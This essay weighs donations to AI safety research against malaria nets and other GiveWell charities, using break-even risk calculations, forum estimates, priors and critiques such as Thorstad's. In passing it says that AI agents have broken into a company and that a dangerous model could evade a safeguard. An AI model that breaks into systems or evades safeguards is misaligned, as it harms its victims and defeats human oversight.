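Suppose an institute with a budget of *B* dollars lowers the probability that everyone dies by *d*, at a time when *N* people are alive. In expectation it saves *d* × *N* lives. If a direct-aid charity saves a life for *c* dollars, the same budget would save *B* ÷ *c* lives there. The two are equal when

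*d* = *B* ÷ (*c* × *N*).

If saving a life costs $5,000 (*c*) and there are eight billion people (*N*), *c* × *N* is $40 trillion. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million, which some writers call a microdoom, saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so it is worth up to $40 million. A $10 million institute matches direct aid if it lowers the risk by one in four million.

Both inputs have moved a little. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a short forum calculation, takes a world population of 8.3 billion from the website Worldometers. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives an average cost per life saved for each of its four recommended programmes in 2022–2024. Together they change the sums as follows:

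| Programme | Cost per life saved | Value of a one-in-a-million reduction | What a $10 million institute must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | $29 million | 1 in 2.9 million |
| Preventive malaria medicine | $4,000 | $33 million | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Cash for childhood vaccinations | $4,500 | $37 million | 1 in 3.7 million |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 | $46 million | 1 in 4.6 million |

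A donor who would otherwise fund vitamin A should therefore require over 50% more expected lives saved per dollar from an institute than a donor who would otherwise fund nets. The round figure of $5,000 per life slightly favours research, since three of the four programmes cost less. GiveWell also estimates that the $1 billion or more it has directed to malaria prevention over 19 years will save over 235,000 lives, or roughly one for every $4,300. The calculations below use $5,000, because most published comparisons do, and assume a world population of 8.3 billion. To match $5,000 per life, a $10 million institute must save 2,000 lives in expectation, which means lowering the risk by about one in 4.2 million.

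A larger budget has to reduce the risk by more to be as cost-effective as nets. The $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo should avert about 67,000 deaths, and to match that, the same money spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk by eight in a million. For the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving plans to commit to safety, security and field-building in 2026, the break-even reduction is 24 in a million. Nobody could observe a change that small, so a donor can use the break-even point to test a belief about an institute but can't check that belief against events.

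The formula assumes that the catastrophe would happen while today's population is still alive and would kill everyone. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would count for a tenth as much. For an institute that mainly prevents smaller disasters, the comparison can leave out extinction, since $10 million still has to save 2,000 lives. The formula also uses the total risk that people now alive will face. If a safeguard removes some danger this year and an equally dangerous model evades it next year, the total has hardly changed. Two people can agree on how much an institute lowers the risk over the next five years but disagree about how much it lowers the total, because one of them expects the dangerous period to last fifty years.

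The calculation counts only people alive today, so it makes no claim about the far future. It treats each of their deaths as equal to a child's death from malaria.

### From the probability of catastrophe to one institute

To estimate what an institute actually achieves, an evaluator can multiply four inputs:

*d* = *P* × *R* × *S* × *U*

*P* is the probability that AI kills everyone within the lifetimes of people alive today. *R* is the share of that risk that safety research could remove. *S* is the institute's share of that research. *U* is the probability that a developer or government uses the institute's work and would have had nothing as good without it.

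People have tried to forecast *P*, and *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* collects several attempts. In a large forecasting tournament, 89 superforecasters (people with strong records on other questions) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while 80 experts on such risks put it at 3%. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5%, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

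There is almost no evidence for *R*. The same post assumes that each doubling of cumulative safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk. Its author took that figure from a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%, and he says that nobody has measured it and that he had to make it up.

*S* depends on how much the world will spend on safety research before dangerous AI arrives, including what companies spend on their own. A $10 million institute does 0.1% of the work if the total is $10 billion, and 1% if it is $1 billion. The three largest funders gave roughly $440 million in 2025 alone, so the 1% figure holds only if dangerous AI arrives soon or relevant research is defined narrowly. The evidence for *U* comes from tracing how particular papers were used.

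The table works the chain through for a $10 million institute, once with inputs that are cautious about research and once with inputs that are optimistic about it. (The optimist about research has to be a pessimist about AI.)

| | Cautious | Optimistic | Optimistic ÷ cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P*, probability of extinction from AI | 0.38% | 10% | 26 |
| *R*, share that research could remove | 0.1% | 20% | 200 |
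| *S*, institute's share of the research | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| *U*, probability that its work is used | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Reduction in risk | 0.0004 in a million | 100 in a million | 263,000 |
| Lives saved in expectation | 3 | 830,000 | 263,000 |
| Cost per life saved | $3.2 million | $12 | |

For the same money, direct aid saves over 600 times as many lives as the institute if we use the cautious inputs, but the institute saves about 400 times as many as direct aid if we use the optimistic ones.

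The share of the risk that research could remove (*R*) affects the result most, by a factor of 200, although the public argument is mostly about the probability of catastrophe. Changing any single input doesn't reverse either donor's conclusion. If the cautious donor raises only *R* to 20%, the institute saves 631 lives, still short of 2,000. If the optimist lowers only *R* to 0.1%, it saves 4,150, still enough. With *R* at 20%, research beats direct aid unless the other three inputs are all cautious, while at 0.1% it does so only if all three are optimistic. Someone who wants to change a donor's mind should therefore spend less time on the danger of AI and more on whether today's research could reduce it.

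A donor who wants to maximise expected value but is unsure which set of inputs to believe should average the results. Weighting the two sets equally gives about 415,000 lives, almost all from the optimistic set. Even if research is otherwise useless, a one-in-400 chance that the optimistic inputs are right is enough to break even. Donors who distrust guessed inputs will resist this averaging more than any other step.

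Multiplying by the institute's share also assumes that every dollar of research removes the same amount of risk. Making AI safe could instead be like winning an election, in which an extra vote matters only if it breaks a tie. A forum writer who modelled it this way guessed that a solution might cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. On those guesses another $10 million looks useless, but only if both are firm. Suppose the cost of a solution could be anything from $100 million to $1 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. If the world is going to spend $1 billion, the chance that an extra $10 million makes the difference is

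ln(1.01) ÷ ln(10,000) ≈ 0.1%.

With a 10% probability of extinction, that lowers the risk by about 100 in a million, the same as in the optimistic set. The result is so favourable because, in the model, a trillion dollars is certain to solve the problem. A donor who thinks it has only a 5% chance of doing so would divide the result by 20.

Research could also raise the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented under *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* that the whole difficulty is getting the sign right. In his view even worthless research does harm, because it distracts people, and exaggerated claims of progress do more harm. Dickens added that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. If an institute's work has a probability *q* of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise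 have lowered it, the expected benefit is multiplied by 1 − 2*q*. At *q* = 10%, 80% of the benefit remains. Another commenter quoted a default of 30% from an older calculator by Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares causes, and at that probability 40% remains. At 50% the expected benefit is zero, however many lives are at stake.

### What others have estimated

Few people have tried this for named organisations. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) listed the questions an evaluator would have to answer about several groups concerned with the long-term future. He did not produce figures that could rank them as GiveWell ranks charities, because that would have required resolving the remaining uncertainties about each group and then converting everything to a common unit. He mostly left out the AI safety organisations that Larks was already reviewing,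 to keep the work manageable. He also warned readers that he might have made mistakes, citing two significant ones in his earlier review of Long-Term Future Fund grants.

Other writers have estimated the value of the whole field's funding, or of one more researcher, instead of judging individual organisations. In one forum exchange, the question was whether to give $500 million to GiveWell's charities or to AI safety groups, for which it would have been about as much as Open Philanthropy had already spent on them. At $5,000 per life, the charities would avert 100,000 deaths. To match that in a world of eight billion people, the safety groups would have to lower the risk of extinction by 12.5 in a million. The person who had asked the question then supplied inputs: an 80% chance of human-level AI in our lifetimes, a 5% chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe, a 10% chance that such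 a catastrophe means extinction, and 1% for the share of the problem that Open Philanthropy's money had solved. Multiplying these gives 40 in a million, or 320,000 lives, about three times as many as direct aid would save.

Neither writer thought a factor of three was decisive, because the inputs were so rough. The writer who set up the comparison thought two of the inputs were too low and pointed out that a catastrophe could kill many people without killing everyone. On the other hand, the next $500 million may well achieve less than the first. The first three inputs multiply to 0.4%, almost exactly the superforecasters' figure. So a donor can accept the most sceptical forecast in circulation and still prefer research, provided that $500 million solves 1% of the problem.

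Another forum writer used three models to estimate how many microdooms one additional safety researcher averts over a career. In the simplest, growth from 350 researchers to 10,000 lowers the risk by ten percentage points, and each newcomer averts ten microdooms. The second has diminishing returns, with an ideally large workforce lowering the risk by 20 points, and the next researcher averts 49 microdooms. In the third, the 350 people then in the field had already lowered the risk by ten points, and a tenth of them were responsible for 90% of that reduction. The average researcher then averts 286 microdooms and the median researcher 31.

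The writer concluded that every model gives at least one microdoom per career, worth $40 million in donations to GiveWell's charities. But the average of 286 comes from dividing ten percentage points by 350 people. Each model assumes that the field lowers the risk by 10 or 20 points and then divides the credit, so none of them gives a sceptic a reason to expect such a large effect. The field has also grown to about 1,100 people, according to a September 2025 count, and dividing ten points among them gives 91 microdooms each.

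*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* is more open to the possibility that research achieves little. In its low estimate, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point. In its middle estimate, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of lowering it by five points. Its author spent a couple of hours on the exercise and called the error bars gigantic.

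SoGive, a charity analysis group, commissioned the work in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026) a few years before it was published. Sempere found the effect of a single researcher too small to picture, so he guessed the good that the whole AI safety community had done and divided it by the community's size. His estimated cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points, or 100 microdooms) ranged from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of $26.7 million. He left out any harm the community had done, but conceded that its part in founding the leading AI companies might make its overall effect negative.

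These results become comparable if a researcher costs $80,000 a year, the figure Holton and Yagudin took from grants to individuals, and works for 20 years where the estimate covers a whole career:

| Estimate | Cost of a one-in-a-million reduction | Against a break-even price of about $41 million |
|---|---|---|
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, low | $160 million | 4 times too expensive |
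| The $500 million comparison | $12.5 million | 3 times better |
| Sempere, median | $270,000 | 150 times better |
| Ten microdooms per career | $160,000 | 260 times better |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, middle | $40,000 | 1,000 times better |

Four of the five estimates favour research, but the five are not independent. Everyone who made them belongs to a community that takes the danger from AI seriously, and people who think safety research is useless rarely calculate its value. An institute that pays for managers, offices and computing can easily spend three times $80,000 per researcher. At that cost, the research in the rows for individual researchers would be a third as cost-effective. If every cost in the table tripled, the same four estimates would still favour research, though the $500 million comparison would be only slightly better than break-even.

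### Lives or years of life

A malaria charity mostly saves small children, while extinction would kill people of every age. People who count lives treat these deaths alike, because they think a woman of 60 has as strong a claim to rescue as a child of two. Health economists usually count years of life instead, because they think the child loses more by dying. Many other people also feel that a child's death is worse.

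Counting years of life saved rather than lives favours direct aid, though not by much if the catastrophe is close. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* counts 58 more years for a child saved at age two, and *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* counts about 43 for the average person alive today. With these figures, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth about $31 million rather than $41 million, and a $10 million institute has to lower the risk by one in three million to match direct aid.

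The gap widens if extinction is further off, because people now alive will have fewer years left to lose. If we treat everyone as average, as that author did, a catastrophe 20 years away would take about 23 years from each person, and the institute would have to achieve one in 1.6 million. This is why the low estimate in the table looks even worse when measured in years of life. Its catastrophe comes after 30 years and takes only ten years from each person, so a year of research, at $80,000, saves about 40 years of life, the equivalent of one person saved. Measured in lives, the same research costs about $19,000 per life saved.

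AI could also change how much a child gains from being saved. An early catastrophe would cut the child's life short. If advanced AI instead helped to eliminate malaria and poverty within a few years, some of the children whom donors save today would have survived without them. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* gives this good outcome a 28.5% chance and assumes that a donation would then keep only a tenth of its value. After a small deduction for catastrophe, a donation to GiveWell's charities is worth 74% of its face value, and the cost of saving a life rises from $4,000 to $5,400. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the good outcome. The author later found that the forecast behind his timing did not exist, so the percentages deserve little weight. The possibility still counts against direct aid, although a child who has malaria this year can't wait for better technology.

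### People alive now and people not yet born

A larger disagreement is about people who will exist only if humanity survives. On one view, an act can be good or bad only for people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Extinction would then be terrible only because it would kill everyone alive, since people who are never born miss nothing. On another view, a future full of good lives is itself valuable, and losing it would be the worst part of extinction.

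Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, made the best-known case for counting future people. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people see it the other way round. As Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* explains, the 80 million survivors of the less deadly war could have trillions of descendants. If those descendants count, any donation that makes extinction even slightly less likely has an enormous expected value.

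The value of reducing existential risk depends on how many lives are at stake, and guesses differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. SoGive's *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* gives a range from the eight billion people now alive to 5 × 10⁵⁵ beings across the universe. Reducing the risk by one basis point would therefore save between 800,000 and 5 × 10⁵¹ lives in expectation. At the higher figure, even a very poor safety paper does more good than any number of malaria nets, provided it lowers the risk at all.

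A donor can count future people without going that far. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which gives 3.3 billion ÷ 0.02, or 165 billion, expected future births. It also assumes a 50% chance that humanity would recover from an AI catastrophe, and estimates that about 90 billion people are at stake. If the risk from other causes were 20% per generation, there would be only about 16 billion expected births, so a donor who thinks civilisation is fragile in general has less reason to fund protection against AI in particular.

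He valued an early-career researcher's work at $5.1 million a year in donations to GiveWell's charities, assuming 90 billion people are at stake. Counting only people alive today divides that by about 11, to roughly $450,000 a year, which is still several times what such a researcher costs. The calculation depends on the misquoted Samotsvety forecast and on other inputs that are as uncertain. One of its checks also looks wrong. Lowering the effect of each doubling of research from 5% to 3% should reduce the answer by about two-fifths, but the post reports a fall to $1 million.

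There are serious objections to counting the future in this way. Nobody knows whether the lives that follow would be good, or whether a safeguard adopted this decade will make any difference in 500 years. To be consistent, we would also have to count the descendants of children saved by nets, which the comparisons above leave out. Counting trillions of future people also magnifies the estimated harm as much as the estimated benefit, so a donor who counts them has a very strong reason not to fund an institute that is even slightly more likely to raise the risk than to lower it.

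A donor doesn't need to settle any of this to prefer research, because the break-even calculation counts only people now alive. But a donor who also counts future people should not be satisfied with break-even. For that donor, almost any reduction in risk beats bed nets, so the useful comparison is with other ways of reducing the risk. Sempere illustrates this with headphones that he valued at $6,000 or more but would have been foolish to buy at that price, since excellent ones cost under $500.

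He proposes two limits for such a donor. The lower limit is all the money available for reducing existential risk divided by the total risk, which gives about $5.4 million per basis point, or $54,000 per microdoom. A project at that price deserves enthusiastic support. The upper limit is about $3 billion per basis point, or $30 million per microdoom, based on the largest effort humanity could mount, with tens of millions of people working for decades to remove the risk entirely. He would reject anything more expensive. An institute would be only as cost-effective as malaria nets at about $41 million per microdoom, which is above even the upper limit.

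The argument in *How much does work in AI safety help the world* implies a far lower standard. Fewer than ten billion people are alive, and together they may have great influence over the future, so a career with less than a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting catastrophe is probably a poor use of one person's share of that influence. A career at that limit would save an expected 0.83 lives among people alive today, which a donation of about $4,200 to a malaria charity could match.

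### Comparing causes under several moral views

Most of these calculations use one moral view and vary the factual assumptions. Rethink Priorities (2026) built a model that varies both and uses it to divide donations among charitable funds. These include GiveWell's All Grants Fund, Longview's Frontier AI Fund, and others that focus on nuclear weapons, biosecurity, lead poisoning and farmed animals.

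The modellers first estimate the range of effects that more money would have at each fund. They then score every fund under several "worldviews", which combine moral commitments with factual beliefs. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* separates years of life saved among people who already exist from years "enabled" for people born later, so a worldview can give the second kind full weight, some weight or none. Some worldviews ignore effects beyond about a century. Others discount distant effects because they may fade, or because nobody can say whether they will be good or bad. A worldview can also penalise a fund for the chance that its grants achieve nothing or do harm. It can also shrink the most favourable 2.5% of the simulated results, which may contain much of the value of AI safety grants.

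For worldviews that take a near-term AI catastrophe seriously, the modellers discount every fund that does not work on AI by the probability of that catastrophe under the worldview. They then give each worldview a share of influence based on how plausible they find it, and allocate an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step, they slightly lower the score of the fund that received the money, because its best opportunities have already been funded. They use six methods to reach a compromise between the worldviews and average the results.

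The result is a portfolio, which suits donors who can't decide between helping children alive today and helping future generations. Rethink Priorities argues that putting everything into one cause would take more confidence in one's moral judgements than anyone should have. The inputs are still open to dispute. The two that matter most here, both named on the methodology page, are how the total risk of extinction is divided among AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and how much particular projects can reduce that risk. Small changes in how the risk is divided can shift a significant part of the money.

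Rethink Priorities discloses that it has received grants from Longview, whose funds it recommends. Nick Laing, a reader, was more worried about the researchers' sympathies, which seemed to him to favour animals and global catastrophes over global health. He thought this mattered because the project involved perhaps hundreds of subjective choices. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that the project's leader had started out in global health research. He asked critics to name the inputs they thought were wrong, since all of them are public. Donors can also use an online tool from Rethink Priorities to substitute their own values and see how the allocation changes.

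The fund had given out just over $700,000 by its first distribution, a tiny fraction of what Coefficient Giving commits. It also rates Longview's AI fund as a whole, so a donor considering one research institute would still have to estimate that institute's share of the work and the chance that anyone uses it.

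## How far the estimates can be trusted

Rethink Priorities lets donors replace its inputs with their own, but nobody can look up the correct values. In September 2025 the video maker Michaël Trazzi asked for a list showing how much a $10 million donation to each AI safety charity would lower the risk of extinction, ideally including GiveWell's best charities. The replies in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* explain why he couldn't have one.

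Michael Dickens answered that nobody could produce these figures with anything close to GiveWell's rigour. An evaluator would have to make up the most important inputs, readers would dispute them, and different inputs would give radically different results. Dickens still thinks such calculations are underrated and wants more people to put numbers on their beliefs. He linked to his own rough model of AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI models treat the interests of animals, as an example. About two hours later, Artūrs Kaņepājs replied that the test had cost roughly $30,000, a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. Publishing an estimate lets people close to a project correct its cost, but nobody can check how much danger the project removed.

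Claire Zabel, who then worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had worked at GiveWell, added that the field changes too fast. By her account, one study that GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, and ChatGPT had existed for less than three. In eight years, a line of research such as interpretability can come into fashion and go out of it. An organisation that works with one political party can lose most of its value in a single election. Zabel also suspected that few small and medium-sized donors would change their giving in response to published estimates, which makes the estimates less worth producing.

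Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested a more modest approach in which an evaluator could state a set of beliefs, estimate what another million dollars would do if those beliefs were true, and repeat the exercise for donors with other beliefs. This would at least separate disputes about AI from disputes about a particular institute. It would not make the estimates precise, because two donors who agree on the probability of catastrophe can still disagree by a factor of 200 about how far research could reduce it. In April 2026 Austin Chen said the grantmaking.ai project was looking for people to do such analysis on a large scale.

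### Why the best-looking estimate is usually too high

When donors use rough estimates to choose the best option, the estimate for the option they choose tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three projects that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with random errors that have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of one unit. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who chooses that project overestimates its value by 0.85 units on average.

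If the projects' true values differ, the chosen project falls short of its estimate by less. When the true values are one unit apart, the average shortfall is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. The analyst still picks the best project 73% of the time in this case, so choosing the project with the highest estimate is sensible as long as nobody expects it to achieve the full estimated value.

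The problem gets worse with more candidates and larger errors. Suppose ten direct-aid charities and ten research institutes all do the same good per dollar. Estimates for the charities are typically wrong by a factor of two, and those for the institutes by a factor of ten. The best-looking charity will then appear about three times as good as it is, and the best-looking institute about 35 times. A donor who ranks all 20 will nearly always choose an institute and wrongly believe it does more good per dollar than the others.

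Estimates of the danger itself may have the same problem, since people often settle on AI after comparing it with other threats. The pseudonymous writer titotal (2026) built a simple model of such a ranking in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, but cautioned that the article is not rigorous science. The forecasts vary enough for this problem to matter. In a survey that titotal describes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not use such forecasts.

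A 50,000-fold correction seems far too large for AI, because thousands of researchers have examined the threat and AI agents have already broken into a company. A correction that large might suit a threat that somebody picked from a long list and never studied again. Donors who ignore the forecasts still have to decide where to give. If they choose malaria nets over research because the forecasts are unreliable, they are acting as if the danger, or the chance of reducing it, were small.

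### Adjusting an estimate towards a prior

Holden Karnofsky proposed a remedy in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging five stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. A beer-rating site gets the same result by adding ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average score of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. This method gives the new restaurant 4.0 and the older one 4.7. The site's average serves as a prior, which is what we would believe before seeing evidence about the particular case. The more reviews there are, the further they shift us from the prior.

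Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky weighted the prior and the estimate by their precision. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *p*, and the estimate is *e* with an error of standard deviation *s*, then the adjusted estimate is

(*m* ÷ *p*² + *e* ÷ *s*²) ÷ (1 ÷ *p*² + 1 ÷ *s*²).

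Because organisations may differ so widely, it is easier to work in powers of ten. On this scale, 0 means that an organisation does as much good per dollar as direct aid, 1 means ten times as much, and −1 means a tenth as much. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of organisations do between a tenth and ten times as much good per dollar as direct aid. The formula then simplifies to *e* ÷ (1 + *s*²). The table applies it to a rough claim and a well-supported one.

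| | Rough claim | Well-supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed value compared with direct aid | 1,000 times (*e* = 3) | 10 times (*e* = 1) |
| Typical error | A factor of 1,000 (*s* = 3) | A factor of 2 (*s* = 0.3) |
| Adjusted estimate in powers of ten | 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 | 1 ÷ 1.09 = 0.92 |
| Median value after adjustment | 2 times | 8 times |
| Mean value after adjustment | 22 times | 10 times |
| Mean if nothing can exceed 100 times | 8 times | 10 times |

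The estimates could realistically be wrong by a factor of 1,000, because the cautious and optimistic calculations for a $10 million institute differed by a factor of 263,000. Using the median leaves almost nothing of the claim of 1,000 times but most of the claim of ten times.

The two organisations rank the other way round by their means, which matters because expected value is a mean. The reversal comes from the prior's long tail, not from the evidence. The prior alone has a mean of about 14 times direct aid because it allows for a few extremely good organisations. About 2% of organisations in the prior are more than 100 times as good as direct aid, and they account for 62% of that mean. The rough claim leaves this long tail in place and raises the mean from 14 to 22. The well-supported claim nearly rules the tail out, so the mean falls from 14 to 10.

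A donor who ranks organisations by their mean estimates would have to prefer one they know nothing about to one that is almost certainly about ten times as good as direct aid. A donor who finds this absurd doesn't really believe in the small chance of enormous impact that raises the first organisation's mean. Capping effectiveness at 100 times that of direct aid lowers the mean for the rough claim to 8, so the well-supported claim ranks higher on both measures, but the cap is as much a guess as the other figures here.

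The centre of the prior also matters, mainly when the evidence is weak. If the typical research organisation is a tenth as good as direct aid, the median for the rough claim falls to a quarter as good as direct aid, but the well-supported claim still comes out nearly seven times better. David Barry, in a comment on Karnofsky's post, showed how much the result depends on the prior's spread. He took an estimate of about $100 per life saved for a type of health charity, assumed that it described one of the best 5%, and worked out the typical charity's cost per life saved. That cost is $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10,000, and $260 if they differ by a factor of ten.

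More evidence helps only if its errors are independent. If four analyses with independent errors of the same typical size each gave 1,000 times, their combined error would be half that of a single analysis, and the adjusted median would rise from 2 to about 8. The estimates of research in the previous section share several assumptions, so their errors are not independent.

Karnofsky doubts that anyone can use a formula to make this adjustment well for real charities. Nobody knows whether the prior for a research institute should come from other research institutes, from charities in general or from everything people do to help others. He would rather state an intuition openly and let others argue with it. He also objects to arbitrary discounts, such as counting only 10% of a claimed benefit, because the right discount depends on how weak the evidence is and how extreme the claim is. But he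 admits that people can use their gut feelings as an excuse to believe what they like, and anyone who dislikes AI safety can say that their prior is low. Writing the prior down at least lets others see how much it affects the conclusion.

### Tiny probabilities of vast benefits

Some critics think the case for AI safety resembles a trick called Pascal's Mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. You don't believe the threat, but you can't be certain it's false, and the stranger can always name a number of victims large enough to outweigh your doubts. Someone who multiplies probabilities by benefits without adjustment will have to pay.

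Under Karnofsky's method, you would refuse to pay the mugger. Suppose the value of your actions is usually near zero, with a standard deviation of one unit, and someone claims that an action is worth *X*, with an error also of about *X*. The adjusted value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1), which is about 0.1 when *X* is 10 and 0.001 when *X* is 1,000, so the larger claim gets the smaller adjusted value. Toby Ord, a philosopher who commented on the post, agreed that raw estimates need adjusting but thought this kind of distribution was wrong for the mugger. The result depends on assuming that extreme values are almost impossible, which is the point in dispute.

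Defenders of AI safety reply that the probabilities they use aren't tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260, and people routinely insure themselves against less likely disasters. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the danger as science fiction, but a donor is betting on the chance that their money prevents the catastrophe. At the break-even point with malaria nets, $1,000 lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 40 billion.

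If the whole field can lower the risk by ten percentage points, as some of the forum calculations assume, each donor contributes to a substantial chance of success, and it would be a mistake for donors to refuse because their own share is small. At the break-even point, however, even $1 billion lowers the risk by only 24 in a million, so donors who dislike relying on small probabilities could accept the whole calculation and still choose nets. The reply about probabilities therefore works only for donors who already think research is far better than break-even.

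### Thorstad's criticisms

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticises the much larger figures that come from counting future generations. He starts with a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, or about 10¹⁶ future lives. On that assumption, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives.

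Thorstad's first objection is that humanity must survive every one of those ten million centuries. Even a 1-in-100-million chance of doing so requires an extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Thorstad notes that many people who make such calculations put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. A safeguard that developers adopt now might reduce the danger for a few decades, but it can hardly reduce it in the year 50,000.

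The second objection is that people who survive one danger still face all the others. If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity will survive only four more centuries on average (0.8 ÷ 0.2). With ten billion lives per century, that is 40 billion future lives. At 1% per century, it would be about a trillion.

To show how much this matters, Thorstad reworks a 2017 study of biological threats by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. In one of their models, spending $250 billion to lower the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. If the spending also lowers the risk only in this century, it rises to $35,000 to $100,000. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. With a total risk of 1% per century, the cost of the biological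 spending is lower, but it is still $1,800 to $5,000 per year of life if the spending helps for only one century.

Thorstad also thinks the future population will be much smaller than these calculations assume. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and many demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then shrink. He cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. On those numbers, preventing extinction would be at most about five times as valuable if we count future generations as it would be if we count only the 8.3 billion people alive now.

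The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that we should allow some chance that existential risk will fall almost to zero. Very advanced AI, for example, might protect humanity from every other threat. If there is a 10% chance that this is possible and a 10% chance that humanity lasts until then, the expected value of the future falls only by a factor of 100, which matters little when estimates run as high as 10⁵² future lives. By the same reasoning, a small chance of a vast population outweighs the demographers' forecasts.

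A donor can use this reply against Thorstad only by accepting the kind of bet that Pascal's mugger offers, where a tiny probability of an enormous payoff decides everything. One reader pointed out that the argument now works only if powerful AI abolishes all other risks, which many donors don't believe it will. Another said that the chance of receiving a reward usually falls as the promised reward grows, so we shouldn't assume that huge promised rewards have huge expected values.

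A more modest reply does not need astronomical numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% per century once the present danger has passed, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Humanity can then expect about 100 more centuries, instead of the four it could expect if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. A donor who believes this can still give future people a lot of weight, unless the demographers are right about births.

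Thorstad's criticisms barely affect a comparison that counts only people alive today. A background risk of 20% per century would take about 5% off the years of life those people stand to lose. The criticisms mainly affect donors who think the research does less good than malaria nets for people alive today, but fund it because they expect the benefits to future generations to make up the difference.

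### When research does harm

Working in powers of ten also hides the possibility of harm, because no power of ten is negative, so a donor has to allow for harm separately. Ord made this point about health charities, some of which do more harm than good. By the earlier formula, a 30% chance of harm as large as the possible benefit leaves 40% of the expected benefit. An institute that would otherwise be worth twice as much as direct aid is then worth only 0.8 times as much, while one worth eight times as much falls to 3.2 times and remains better than direct aid. If the possible harm were more than 2.3 times as large as the possible benefit, the same 30% chance would make the expected value negative for any institute.

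Safety research can do harm by making AI more useful and so speeding up its development, as reinforcement learning from human feedback may have done. If the world spends $1 billion a year on safety research, bringing dangerous AI forward by one week means about $19 million less research is done before it arrives. If a $10 million institute's methods caused that speed-up, the field would lose almost twice as much research as the institute funded.

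This harm, like the benefit, is smaller if companies would soon have invented the same methods themselves. Henry, the critic who thought they would have invented most safety methods, can't also say that nonprofits greatly accelerated AI by inventing them first. If a company would have found a method a month later, the nonprofit deserves credit and blame for only that month. The net effect then depends on whether having the method a month earlier did more to make AI safe or to make it powerful. A method for detecting break-ins by AI agents probably does more for safety than one that makes agents better at following long instructions, although companies could use the first as a reason to give agents more freedom.

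Research can also lend a developer false credibility. Suppose a respected nonprofit tests a model for one dangerous ability and finds nothing. The company advertises the result, and an official who was planning to demand stricter tests decides they are unnecessary. The model then causes harm in a way nobody tested for. The nonprofit's report could be entirely accurate and still have made the public less safe. This danger is greatest for organisations that test or advise companies, and small for a theorist whose work no company mentions. A donor can check whether a tester has ever published something a developer disliked, and whether it corrected a company that exaggerated its findings.

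Nobody has measured how often safety research backfires, so the 30% is only an illustration. But leaving harm out of the calculation means assuming that the chance is zero, which is hard to defend given the record of human feedback.

### Splitting donations, asking for evidence, or delegating

Donors can respond to this uncertainty by dividing their money between causes. Coefficient Giving calls its version worldview diversification. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, as saying that the logic of a cause can be "really compelling and a little bit totalizing". He would rather step back than commit everything to that logic. A donor who gives $5,000 to malaria nets and $5,000 to research will save about one life even if the research proves worthless. Splitting also makes sense for a very large funder, because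 its first $100 million in any field will pay for better projects than its fifth $100 million.

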